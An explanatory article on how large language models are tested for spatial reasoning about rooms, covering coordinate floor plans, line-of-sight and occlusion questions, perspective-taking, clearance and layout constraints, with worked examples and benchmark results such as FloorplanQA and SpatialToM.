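# Spatial reasoning in large language models: layouts, visibility, clearance and routes, and the effect of model size

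## How a room is put to a language model, and how its answers are scored

Spatial reasoning means working out how objects lie in relation to one another, such as how far apart two of them are, whether one hides another from view, whether a third would fit beside them, and how to walk around them all. People do much of this by looking, but large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt it from text alone. Software for architecture, interior design and robotics already stores rooms as lists of objects with coordinates, and anyone can paste such a list into a model's input and write a question underneath.

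### Tokens, parameters and output limits

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". At each step the model predicts a likely next token from the text so far, including its own output. A model without a calculator can therefore do the arithmetic for a geometry problem either inside the network, while producing a single token, or in the text, by writing out intermediate steps that become part of its input.

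A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Models in spatial tests range from under 1 billion parameters to about a trillion. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, gives both counts, with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. It is not obvious which count to treat as the model's size, and any claim that links accuracy to size depends on that choice.

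Reasoning models are given extra training to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, this chain can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Users can cap the output, and the cap covers both the hidden steps and the visible answer. Truncation occurs when a model reaches the cap and stops, sometimes before writing any of the visible answer. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens, and a test with a lower cap will record some failures that have little to do with spatial reasoning.

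### A room as a list of coordinates

The example below describes a room 4 metres wide and 6 metres deep, with a sofa and a table in it. It is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

```json
{
  "boundary": [[0, 0], [4, 0], [4, 6], [0, 6]],
  "furniture": [
    {"name": "sofa",  "bottom_left": [0.3, 4.0], "top_right": [2.8, 5.0]},
    {"name": "table", "bottom_left": [1.2, 2.0], "top_right": [2.8, 3.2]}
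  ]
}
```

The room's boundary is a polygon, given as a list of corner coordinates in metres, starting at the bottom left. Each piece of furniture has a name and a bounding box defined by two opposite corners. The sofa has corners at (0.3, 4.0) and (2.8, 5.0), so it measures 2.5 m by 1.0 m. The table has corners at (1.2, 2.0) and (2.8, 3.2), so it measures 1.6 m by 1.2 m. If the second coordinate increases to the north, the sofa is north of the table, with 0.8 m of floor between them. The plan doesn't include heights, so a coffee table blocks a line of sight just as a wardrobe does.

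Boxes like these suit furniture that stands square to the walls. A chair turned by 30 degrees or an L-shaped sofa needs a polygon instead, which makes the object's center harder to compute. The center of a box is the average of two opposite corners, but finding the center of an irregular polygon requires the shoelace formula, a sum of products over every corner.

Questions about such a room fall into four kinds, according to the work an exact answer takes. Measuring means applying a fixed formula to one or two objects, for example to find the distance from the middle of the sofa to the middle of the table. Seeing means drawing a straight line between two points and testing every object to find which ones the line crosses. A line from the middle of the north wall to the middle of the south wall, for example, crosses both the sofa and the table. Checking constraints means deciding whether an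 arrangement satisfies a rule, such as no overlaps, nothing through a wall, or enough space to pass. Planning means finding the best of many candidates, such as the shortest route that keeps clear of the furniture. The last two kinds overlap. Checking whether a chest would fit anywhere in the room also takes a search, but the search can stop at the first free spot.

### Text instead of pictures

A test could also show the same room as a drawing to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model might then answer wrongly because it misread the drawing, for example by placing the sofa's right edge at 2.6 m instead of 2.8 m, even if its reasoning was sound. It might also read the drawing correctly and reason badly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, object that image tests usually score reading and reasoning together as one ability. For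 the same reason, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, gave their models grid coordinates and no images.

Prose descriptions can be as vague as everyday talk about space, so *SpatialText* (2026) combines human-annotated descriptions of natural scenes with program-generated block scenes whose layout is exact. Guo and colleagues had models write descriptions of images, so each of their questions depends on what the description kept. They used a reasoning model and then human experts to remove questions with missing information. Coordinates leave nothing to interpret, but they replace perception with arithmetic, and a model that has the layout right can still multiply incorrectly.

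### FloorplanQA

Most of the detailed evidence about rooms comes from one benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues released the first version, *PlanQA*, in July 2025, with 1,800 layouts, ten types of question and results for eleven models. The claim that accuracy levels off at about 30 billion parameters comes from this version. An enlarged version, *FloorplanQA*, appeared in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It has 2,000 layouts with eight questions each, for a total of 16,000 questions, and results for fifteen models from 2025. The 2025 abstract says that models often fail to generalise when a layout changes slightly, whereas the 2026 abstract describes them as mostly robust to small spatial changes.

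Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the layouts, split equally among kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. Automatic checks rejected about a third of its proposals for faults such as overlapping furniture or a blocked door. Every object in these synthetic layouts is a box aligned with the walls, like the sofa above. The other 200 layouts are human-authored and come from the Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD), a collection of 3D interiors that people designed on computers. Rodionov and colleagues flattened those interiors into plans and removed small objects such as vases and cushions. Rooms in the two sets hold about the same number of objects, ten to twelve on average. But the human-authored plans average 152 corner points, compared with 41 to 47 for the synthetic room types, and 4.4 overlapping pairs of objects (not counting rugs), compared with 0.5 to 1.8.

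Each prompt contains one layout, one question, and instructions to work step by step and put the final answer on the last line in a fixed format. The models have no tools, code or images. Eight of the fifteen are standard models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The other seven are reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The standard models also write out steps, because the prompt requires it, but they lack the reasoning models' special training.

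Ordinary geometry software supplies the answer key. Shapely, a Python library for polygons, computes the areas and overlaps, and A*, a textbook search algorithm, finds the routes. Put to the example room, the eight tasks look like this:

| Task | Question for the example room | Exact answer | Correct if | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | How far is the middle of the sofa from the middle of the table? | 1.95 m | within 2% | Measuring |
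| View angle | What angle does the line from sofa to table make with north? | 166.7° | within 2% | Measuring |
| Placement | Can a chest of 2.5 m by 1.0 m go in without overlapping anything? | Yes | same answer | Constraints |
| Visibility | Which objects does the line from sofa to table cross on the way? | None | same set of objects | Constraints |
| Repositioning | How far north can the table slide before it touches something? | 0.8 m | within 2% | Constraints |
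| Free space | How much floor is empty? | 19.58 m² | within 5% | Planning |
| Max box | How large is the largest empty rectangle? | 8 m² | within 2% | Planning |
| Shortest path | What is the shortest route from sofa to table with 15 cm of clearance? | Straight across the gap | two separate scores (see below) | Planning |

For numbers the test is relative error. With ŷ for the model's answer and y for the exact one, the answer passes if

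|ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ 0.02,

or 0.05 for free space. Anything from 1.92 m to 1.99 m passes as the distance between sofa and table. A model that forgets the table when it adds up the furniture answers 21.5 m² for the empty floor and fails, since the limit is about 20.6 m². The rule is hard on small quantities: it allows an error of 1.6 cm on a gap of 0.8 m, and of one millimetre on a gap of 5 cm. Still, the exact threshold seems to matter little for comparisons. When Rodionov and colleagues moved it between 0.5% and 5% on six of the models, accuracy rose smoothly and the ranking stayed the same.

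A route gets two scores. The first is whether it is valid, meaning that it stays at least 15 cm from every obstacle, even if it is roundabout. The second is whether its Fréchet distance from the reference route is at most 0.6 m. If a person walks one route from start to finish and a dog walks the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way.

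Answer formatting explains few of the models' errors. Unreadable answers made up at most 3.1% of any model's output, and extracting answers more leniently moved no model's score by more than 0.3 points. The notation used for the layouts sometimes mattered more. In the 2026 version, three models read the human-authored layouts in XML, another text format, and their scores on three tasks shifted by no more than 5 points, about what chance would produce with 200 layouts. In the 2025 version, the same change on synthetic kitchens raised GPT-4.1 from 75.5% to 89.6% at listing the objects on a line, and DeepSeek-R1 from 83.6% to 93.7% at repositioning. Rodionov and colleagues describe accuracy as stable for most question types, but those two gains are large enough that a difference of a few points between two models on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

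### The result by tier

Averaged over the fifteen models, with a route counted as correct if it is valid, accuracy was as follows:

| Tier | Synthetic layouts | Human-authored layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 89% | 46% |
| Constraints | 72% | 46% |
| Planning | 35% | 12% |

The planning tier includes free space and the largest rectangle as well as routes. Finding the largest rectangle requires a search, while free space is the area of the room minus the floor that the furniture covers, with any overlap counted once. The models averaged about 90% on free space in kitchens, where little overlaps, and about 22% in living rooms, where rugs lie under much of the furniture. So neither the 35% nor the fall to 12% measures planning in the ordinary sense.

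Truncation distorts the second column more than the first. FloorplanQA capped output at 4,096 to 12,288 tokens, less than half of what OpenAI suggests as a starting allowance, and counted truncated answers as wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hit its cap on 51% of all questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 31%, and GPT-5 on 4%. Irregular polygons require long calculations, and on the human-authored layouts Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to finish 86.5% of the simplest questions, which ask for the distance between two objects. It answered 93% of the ones it finished correctly.

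The per-task tables of Rodionov and colleagues also give accuracy for completed answers only. On this basis, with each model weighted equally, accuracy on measuring tasks is about 91% for synthetic layouts and 67% for human-authored ones, a drop of about 24 points instead of 43. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, since the answers short enough to finish will tend to be for easier plans. Even so, a good part of the apparent drop on human-authored rooms comes from models running out of tokens, and a higher token limit might have changed the results considerably.

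### What "the gap" can mean

Writers on this subject often use "gap in spatial ability" to mean different things. Guo and colleagues use "spatial gap" first for the difference between questions about neighbouring objects and questions about a whole scene, and later for the difference between language models and their vision-language counterparts. Three comparisons matter most for rooms.

Testers can compare scores on hard tasks with scores on easy ones. On FloorplanQA's synthetic layouts, scores are 54 points lower for planning than for measuring. This gap helps find weak spots, but its size depends on which tasks and models the testers chose. Sidhu and Hockenmaier had models follow directions such as "right 2, forward 1" on a flat grid, where left and right depend on which way the walker is facing. Mistral-7B, a small model, reached the correct final cell in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B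 in 49%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of early 2026, reached it every time. Navigation was no longer a hard task for Gemini 3 Pro, though the model still scored about 87 out of 100 on identifying shapes from lists of coordinates.

Comparing the models with an exact solver is a stricter test. Geometry software, which is free and runs on a laptop, scores 100% on FloorplanQA because it was used to produce the answer key. The models scored 11 points lower on measuring in synthetic rooms and 65 points lower on planning. This comparison matters most for deciding whether to trust a model's unaided answer about a floor plan.

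Rodionov and colleagues report no human scores for FloorplanQA, and it is not clear how to test people fairly. Someone given only 152 pairs of coordinates would probably struggle to work out what blocks a view, which someone with a drawing would see at a glance. Guo and colleagues report a human baseline for their text-only test of 3,892 questions. People scored 74.4%, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, and guessing would have scored 27.3%. People did better on the layout of a scene (80% to 44.5%), but the model did better at working out how the viewer or an object had moved (92.8% to 83%).

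Human answers can't replace the exact answer in scoring either. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page describes a test in which AI agents turn photographs of apartments into floor plans, scored from 0 (random) to 1 (a perfect plan). The human baseline, measured on a subset of the apartments, is about 0.59, so a model could score higher than people and still connect the wrong rooms.

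## Visibility and occlusion

Visibility tests for language models, with questions such as "Can you see the window from the door?", cover at least four different tasks. A model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another.

The narrowest, the line-of-sight test, asks only which objects lie on the straight line between two points, and it has an exact answer.

A view from a viewpoint adds an eye that faces somewhere. For a viewer at O who faces along the unit vector f and has a field of view of angle θ, a point P is in view if the line of sight from O to P is clear and

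(P − O) · f ≥ |P − O| cos(θ/2).

Suppose the example room has a door at (3.5, 0) in the south wall and a window centred on (2.5, 6) in the north wall. For someone standing at the door and facing north, the middle of the window is about 9° to the left. If they turn to face west, it is about 81° to their right, which is outside a 90° field of view regardless of where the furniture is.

Perspective-taking means working out what another observer can see. The geometry is the same, but the model has to track two views separately and often has to remember what each observer saw earlier. Completion means inferring the hidden part of a partly covered object. For example, working out how many tyres a truck has when half of them are hidden requires knowledge of trucks, because no formula gives the answer.

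### The line-of-sight test by hand

Take the segment from the door to the window. For any corner (x, y) of a piece of furniture, compute

s = 6(3.5 − x) − y.

The result is positive if the corner lies west of the line, negative if it lies east and zero if it lies on the line. An object whose corners all have the same sign is clear of the line. An object with corners on both sides blocks the line if the crossing falls between the two endpoints, which it must here because both endpoints are on the walls.

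| Corner | Table | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| South-west | 11.8 | 15.2 |
| South-east | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| North-east | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| North-west | 10.6 | 14.2 |

All four corners of the table are west of the line, and the nearest is 16 cm from it. The sofa's north-east corner is east of the line and its other three corners are west, so the line crosses the sofa, entering through the east side at (2.8, 4.2) and leaving through the north side at about (2.67, 5). The correct answer is therefore the sofa alone. Comparing only coordinate ranges would be quicker, but it would wrongly add the table, because the table overlaps the line's range in both x (2.5 to 3.5) and y (0 to 6).

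The method also works for irregular polygons, but it takes one calculation per corner. FloorplanQA's human-authored plans therefore need over three times as many calculations as its synthetic rooms.

FloorplanQA's visibility task uses only this test. Rodionov and colleagues draw the line between the centres of two objects and leave those two out of the answer. The task leaves out height, as the plans do, and facing direction. The 2025 version had a separate question about the angle between an object's facing direction and the direction of a target, but it never combined that angle with obstacles. The task also leaves out partial cover. If the window is one metre wide, a viewer at the door whose eyes are below the top of the sofa can still see the easternmost 34 cm of the window, so the sofa hides only about two-thirds of it.

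### How well models find what is on the line

The table gives accuracy for nine of the fifteen models. The synthetic column shows the range across kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. In the first two columns, truncated answers count as wrong.

| Model | Synthetic rooms | Human-authored plans | Truncated on human-authored plans | Human-authored, finished answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 97–98% | 70.5% | 11.5% | 80% |
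| GPT-5 mini | 96–98% | 39% | 56.5% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 94–95% | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92–94% | 70% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75–88% | 46.5% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53–63% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52–71% | 10% | 87% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11–27% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 100% (one plan) |
| Devstral Small | 10–19% | 9% | 0% | 9% |

The table shows that some language models can handle occlusion. Several models from 2025 were close to perfect on rooms made of boxes, with no tools and no picture. Among the standard models, those without special training for reasoning, Qwen3-235B did best. However, it hit its token limit more often than most of the others, which suggests that it wrote out more of the work.

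Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored poorly, but for different reasons. Gemini ran out of tokens on 73% to 88% of the synthetic rooms and answered at least 95% of the rest correctly. Claude finished at least 99% of its answers but got about four in ten of them wrong. A higher token limit would probably have improved Gemini's score but not Claude's.

The scoring also exaggerates the differences between models, because one wrong object makes the whole list wrong. Suppose a model judges ten objects that might be on the line, each independently. If it is right about each object 95% of the time, it gets the whole list right 60% of the time. At 85% per object, it gets the whole list right only 20% of the time. These whole-list scores are roughly what Claude Sonnet 4 got on the two sets of rooms. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and most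 will involve near misses like the table above. But a model that scores 20% may still be right about most of the furniture.

Every model scored lower on human-authored plans. Truncated answers don't fully explain the drop, because GPT-5 finished every answer on these plans and its score still fell from about 95% to 57%.

The 2025 version of the benchmark, *PlanQA*, is much less clear about this ability. Rodionov and colleagues first predict that occlusion questions will be unusually hard. In their results, "visual logic", which includes occlusion, is one of the two highest-scoring categories, but they note that even large models struggle with some occlusion tasks. In their conclusion, they say that models answer line-of-sight questions reliably, with accuracy above 95%.

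The per-model results support only part of this. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% to 97% and was the only model for which "above 95%" was true. GPT-4.1 scored 85% to 94% and Qwen3-32B 81% to 87%. The other eight models scored between 1% and 33%, and the average over all eleven was about 31%. The angle questions in the same category averaged 48%, so pooling the two sets of questions doesn't explain the conclusion either. In the 2025 data, only a few models could do the test, but by the 2026 version most of the models on the list could.

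Those results also cast doubt on GPT-4.1's apparent gain from XML on this task. In the main results, it scored 93.5% in the same kitchens with JSON, higher than its 89.6% with XML. If 93.5% is the right baseline, XML did not improve its score. A drawing alongside the coordinates might help, but Rodionov and colleagues tried that only for free space and the largest rectangle.

### Objects partly hidden in photographs

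Photographs can show partly hidden objects, which floor plans leave out. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. They started with photographs that showed the target object in full, so that they would know what was hidden, and pasted a computer-generated object into the foreground. The pasted object covered part of the target in some images and none of it in others. Human reviewers selected the 1,365 images from about 40,000 composites, discarding those that looked unnatural.

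They tested 22 vision-language models. For comparison, three volunteers answered 500 questions each.

| Question | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly cover that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly covered? | 50% | 76.9% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| A further deduction from the complete object | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
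| What share of the object is covered? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

Averaged over the five tasks, people scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 62.2%. The result in the second row is the most surprising, because the question requires no deduction. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.4% on it, about the 50% expected from guessing, yet it picked the right description of a complete object from four similar options 60% of the time.

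Liu and colleagues trace part of this to a bias towards answering "no". Many models reported that an object was covered only when the evidence was overwhelming, and more than half of the open models missed over half of the covered objects. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it 61% of the time. Average accuracy at choosing the right description also fell, from 57% for objects less than a fifth covered to 37% for those at least two-fifths covered.

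Bigger models and longer reasoning helped only a little. InternVL3 scored 46.0% with 14 billion parameters, 51.2% with 38 billion and 51.0% with 78 billion. The 38-billion version also has a vision component about twenty times larger than the 14-billion version's, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the language model alone. Turning on extended reasoning added about 5 points for each of the three models that allowed the comparison.

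The images are composites, so the exact scores may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The 27-point gap between models and people is too wide for the use of composites to explain much of it, but the gap applies to the models of August 2025.

### Deciding whether a photograph shows something

The Visibility Benchmark, introduced in *VB* (Tripathi, March 2026), tests whether a model can judge if a photograph supports a short claim, such as that a laundry basket is visible or a sign is readable. The model can answer "true" or "false", or abstain. The items come in 100 families, each built around a photograph and a false claim about it. Tripathi then changed one thing in the scene, for example by moving an object into the frame, and took the picture again, which made the claim true. Rewording the claim had the same effect. Each family therefore has three scored items, for a total of 300.

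This construction exposes models that answer from habit. In families where GPT-4o answered the original item correctly, it also answered correctly for 89% of the reworded questions and 80% of the changed photographs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 87% and 66%. Six of the nine models did better with reworded questions than with changed photographs.

The headline score is harder to interpret because it combines accuracy, confidence and the paired results. The leaders were GPT-4o at 0.728, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.727 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.678. Seventy percent of the score comes from a measure that gives a correct answer the model's stated confidence, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong answer zero. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the items it answered, at 85%, but it abstained on 78 of the 300 items and scored 0.625 overall. Because an abstention usually scores less than a correct answer, abstaining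 that often generally raises the score only if the model would have got most of those items wrong.

A bigger problem is that two of the three scored items in each family have the answer "true", so a program that always said "true" with full confidence would be right 67% of the time. Its headline score would be about 0.50, higher than three of the nine models. If abstentions count as wrong, only GPT-4o (79%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (77%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75%) beat that program on plain accuracy. The paired results are therefore better evidence than the ranking.

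Tripathi reports no human score, though people would presumably score near the top because the answer key is defined as what a careful person would say. The benchmark also has a perspective-taking part with only 21 items, such as whether Bob knows that Alice cannot see a card. GPT-4o got 20 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14, which is also the score for always answering "true".

### What another agent can see

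Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialToM*, published a much larger test of perspective-taking in November. They used VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, to produce images and 812 video clips in which one agent explores a home and watches a second agent do the same. The model receives what the first agent saw and answers 1,172 questions of 14 types, mostly about the second. The simulator records where everything was, so the researchers could compute who saw what and when. Four models of late 2026 answered directly from the images, with these results:

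| Question about the other agent | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these objects can it see? | 82% | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| Which object is hidden from it (or the reverse)? | 71% | 65% | 48% | 45% |
| Which object did it never see? | 63% | 57% | 43% | 41% |
| What has it seen, and in what order? | 42% | 61% | 36% | 26% |
| What does it believe after an object was moved? | 43% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
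| Average of all 14 types | 65% | 62% | 47% | 37% |

Current models are still far from reliable at judging from pictures what someone else can see, and they do worse when asked what that person remembers or believes. The main text reports no human accuracy, so the gap between models and people is unknown.

A second experiment by Yin and colleagues helps locate the difficulty. They gave GPT-6 Astra 280 of the questions with a written record of the simulated home, listing object positions, camera positions and each agent's actions. The record replaced the videos, but questions about still images kept their images. The model still had to work out who could see what. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 87%. On the three visibility tasks at the top of the table, with twenty questions each, accuracy rose from 75% to 95%, from 65% to 85% and from 55% to 90%.

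This fits what FloorplanQA found with text alone. A strong model can usually work out which objects block others when it is given their positions, and much of the difficulty lies in extracting those positions from an image. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the records also contained facts that the cameras never showed.

Some errors remained even with the written record. In 14 cases, the other agent had seen an object arrive somewhere but could not tell which of two identical objects it was, so the correct answer was that the agent was uncertain. GPT-6 Astra gave that answer in 5 cases and attributed a definite belief to the agent in the rest. On another task it made the opposite mistake, answering "unsure" to all 20 questions although ten had a definite answer. Better geometric reasoning would not fix these errors, because they are failures to track what someone knows.

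Keeping notes had mixed effects. Writing a running summary of the scene before answering raised Gemini 4 Argon's average from 65% to 72% but slightly lowered GPT-6 Astra's. Building a structured map of objects and relations instead made all four models worse at picking out hidden objects. Some early misjudgements about visibility stayed in the notes from one update to the next.

### When asking about a view changes the choice

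Many tests of perspective-taking require a model to report what someone sees and then act for that person. If the report is right but the action is wrong, researchers conclude that the model understands the other view but fails to use it. Guo, Ren and colleagues showed in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (October 2026) that asking what the person sees can itself cause the wrong action.

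The test adapts the Director Task, which psychologists have used with people since 2000. Each scene shows the model a table with three or four numbered blocks and, on the far side, a figure called the director. An opaque partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". The expected answer is the largest block that the director can see. The two versions of the prompt are identical except that in one, the model lists the blocks visible to the director before choosing. Each model answered each of 160 scenes five times.

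Without the first question, five of the six GPT models in this comparison chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. With it, the share rose by 12 to 88 percentage points on all six, and by 17 points on Qwen3.8-27B. The lists of visible blocks were mostly correct, so many of the models chose the block after correctly stating that the director could not see it.

The researchers detected no such effect in xAI's Grok 4.6 or Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B. They tested GPT-6 Astra only on the version with the extra question, and it chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

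In control experiments, asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of which ones the director could see, changed the GPT models' choices by at most 5.4 points. Telling the model which blocks were visible had far less effect than asking it. Asking about visibility first raised wrong answers by at most 3.6 points when the second question was which block the director *means*, rather than which one the model will move. Guo and colleagues conclude that answering a question about the director's view leads the model to interpret the next question as being about its own view.

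Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. When the first question was included, 39% of its reasoning traces took "the largest block" to mean the largest one the model could see, compared with 12% when it was left out. In 318 of the 334 cases where the model chose the hidden block, its trace treated the block as one the director could not see. Changes to the wording also support it. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered the rate of wrong choices on the six GPT models by 12 to 76 points. With an added sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the unseen blocks and refers only to visible ones, the share of replies that gave a correct report but chose the hidden block fell to under 1% on every model.

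The hidden-block choice may not have been an error. The original prompt specified when the director could see a block but not what the director knew, and people sometimes refer to things they can't currently see. Adults also make this kind of mistake in the human version, where the rules are clearer. Nobody has yet checked whether asking people the visibility question first would change their choices too.

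For testing, the size of the effect matters more than its direction. In an earlier, similar design that Guo and colleagues cite, asking first what the director could see *raised* correct moves from 12% to 59% on average over nine models. A test that always asks this question first can therefore make a model look much worse or much better at using another person's view than it is, and the test's results alone can't show which. An easy remedy is to run the same items again without the first question. FloorplanQA avoids the problem because each prompt contains a single question.

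A planning case in SpatialToM also avoids the problem of an earlier question steering the answer. Yin and colleagues made two videos in which a partner heads for one of two cabinets and the model has to choose the other. In separate prompts, GPT-6 predicted the partner's destination correctly both times. When asked only for a plan, it chose the same cabinet in both videos, so it duplicated the partner's choice in one of them. However, two plans that nobody carried out are limited evidence of a general weakness.

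## Fit, clearance and checking a layout against rules

An object fits in a room if, at some position and some angle, it lies inside the walls and overlaps nothing. Clearance adds a distance to this. If O is the floor that the other objects cover and c is the required clearance, a placement of an object C is acceptable when

C lies inside the room, and every point of C is at least c away from O.

Geometry software usually checks clearance by growing every obstacle outwards by the required distance c and testing whether the object C overlaps any of the grown shapes. Walls are often exempt when the object is furniture, because a chest can stand against a wall, but a person walking past needs some distance from both the chest and the wall.

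### A chest in the example room

Suppose a chest 2.5 m long and 1.0 m deep has to fit in the example room from earlier, which is 4 m wide and 6 m deep. With no clearance and the long side running east to west, the centre of the chest must stay at least 1.25 m from the east and west walls and 0.5 m from the north and south walls. To keep the chest off the table, its centre must also stay outside the table's outline grown by the same amounts, which is a box from (−0.05, 1.5) to (4.05, 3.7). That box blocks the whole width of the room, as does the sofa's, which runs from y = 3.5 to y = 5.5.

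The centre can therefore lie anywhere between y = 0.5 and y = 1.5, in the strip south of the table. It can also lie at exactly y = 5.5, where the chest fills the one-metre strip behind the sofa and touches both the sofa and the north wall. That position is valid only if touching doesn't count as overlapping. If the chest is rotated 90 degrees, it also fits along the east wall, or against the west wall beside the table, since both strips are 1.2 m wide.

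Two rules of the kind that *FloorplanQA* used when furnishing its synthetic rooms narrow the options. Furniture must leave 0.75 m for walking, and the floor in front of a door must stay empty to a depth equal to the door's width. In this example, the door is 0.9 m wide and centred on (3.5, 0). The spots by the side walls fail because they leave at most 0.2 m between the chest and the table, and the spot behind the sofa fails because it leaves no space to walk. The chest still fits south of the table, but its centre must now lie between x = 1.25 and x = 1.8 and between y = 0.5 and y = 0.75, a rectangle of 55 by 25 cm.

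Fit is easy to check when boxes are placed at right angles. A roll of carpet 7 m long and 10 cm thick fits in the empty room only along the diagonal, so an exact test has to check angles as well as positions. The placement question in *FloorplanQA* allows any rotation but requires no clearance.

### Checking a layout and constructing one

Checking a finished layout takes a fixed amount of work. Two boxes that stand square to the walls do not overlap if one lies entirely west, east, north or south of the other, so each pair needs at most four comparisons. Twelve objects make 66 pairs, or at most 264 comparisons, which a patient person could do by hand.

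Constructing a layout that passes is a different problem from checking one, because the objects constrain each other. Sliding the chest away from the door may push it up against something else, which then has to move too. Deciding whether a single chest fits falls between the two. It is hardest when the answer is "no", because every position and angle has to be ruled out.

Tests of layout construction also differ in what they accept. *Co-DSL* (2026) calls a layout "valid" if nothing overlaps, floats or leaves the room, and "solved" only if it also meets every constraint the system derived from the request. *RenoLayout* (2026), which redesigns homes, passes a design only if it triggers none of 22 violation flags. Some of its designs for small homes failed because the furniture blocked a door or left a hallway too narrow.

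General-purpose language models did poorly at constructing room layouts in 2025. *BIM-Native Tokenization for Constraint-Aware Room Layout Synthesis* (2025) compared them with a specialised system on 50 rooms. Coverage reflects how much of the required furniture a layout includes, and navigability reflects how much room it leaves to walk around the furniture. The specialised system scored 98.1 for coverage and 79.2 for navigability. The best scores from any text-only language model were 68.3 for coverage and 18.9 for navigability.

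### Why many constraints are harder than one

As with the lists of objects on a line of sight, small error rates compound. With independent errors, a model that gets each check right with probability p gets all n right with probability pⁿ. At 98% per check, that gives

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so a model that is nearly always right about one rule gets a list of twenty completely right only two times in three.

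The same arithmetic applies to the rules themselves. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) uses a program that tests the shapes of rooms and judges each floor plan by its worst room. Shao notes that a threshold that rejected 5% of real rooms would reject about 30% of real plans, which is the rate expected for seven-room plans if rooms fail independently.

When errors are not independent, the chance of getting every check right depends on how the errors are related. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold in every case. The chance is at most the accuracy on the worst check, and at least one minus the sum of the error rates. For twenty checks at 98% accuracy each, it ranges from 60% if errors never occur together to 98% if they always do.

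Errors in a room layout are likely to cluster, because a model that misreads one coordinate of the sofa will get several checks involving the sofa wrong and may get everything else right. This makes a fully correct list more likely than pⁿ. *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests written instructions without geometry, found the same pattern in all 14 of its models. They met both of two constraints 3 percentage points more often than they would if errors were independent, and all of three constraints 6 points more often, apparently because some tasks are hard in every respect.

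But p can also fall as the list grows. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), another test of written instructions, the chance of meeting any one of k instructions was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1). With eight instructions, models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, models would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so failures clustered here too, although some of the difference comes from averaging over strong and weak models. The 67% figure is therefore only a guide. It is too low if errors cluster, and too high if a model that is 98% accurate on one rule at a time gets worse when it has to handle twenty.

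### Placement and repositioning in FloorplanQA

*FloorplanQA* includes placement tasks, where the model must decide whether an object fits, and repositioning tasks, where it must work out how far an object can slide. Repositioning is the simpler calculation. The model has to ignore everything outside the moving object's path, find the nearest remaining obstacle, and subtract to get the distance to it.

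The table gives accuracy for eight of the fifteen models and the average for all fifteen. "Finished" means accuracy on the human-authored plans, excluding truncated answers.

| Model | Placement: synthetic | Placement: human-authored | Finished | Repositioning: synthetic | Repositioning: human-authored | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84–92% | 85% | 85% | 83–90% | 60.5% | 61% |
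| Qwen3-235B | 77–90% | 82% | 88% | 79–91% | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81–91% | 75.5% | 90% | 84–93% | 53.5% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69–88% | 72% | 72% | 71–79% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 61–85% | 70% | 96% | 78–86% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60–78% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 56–64% | 47% | 47% |
| Devstral Small | 56–74% | 54.5% | 57% | 15–25% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36–60% | 16% | 100% (32 plans) | 85–91% | 18.5% | 77% |
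| Average of fifteen | 74% | 66% | 81% | 71% | 38% | 52% |

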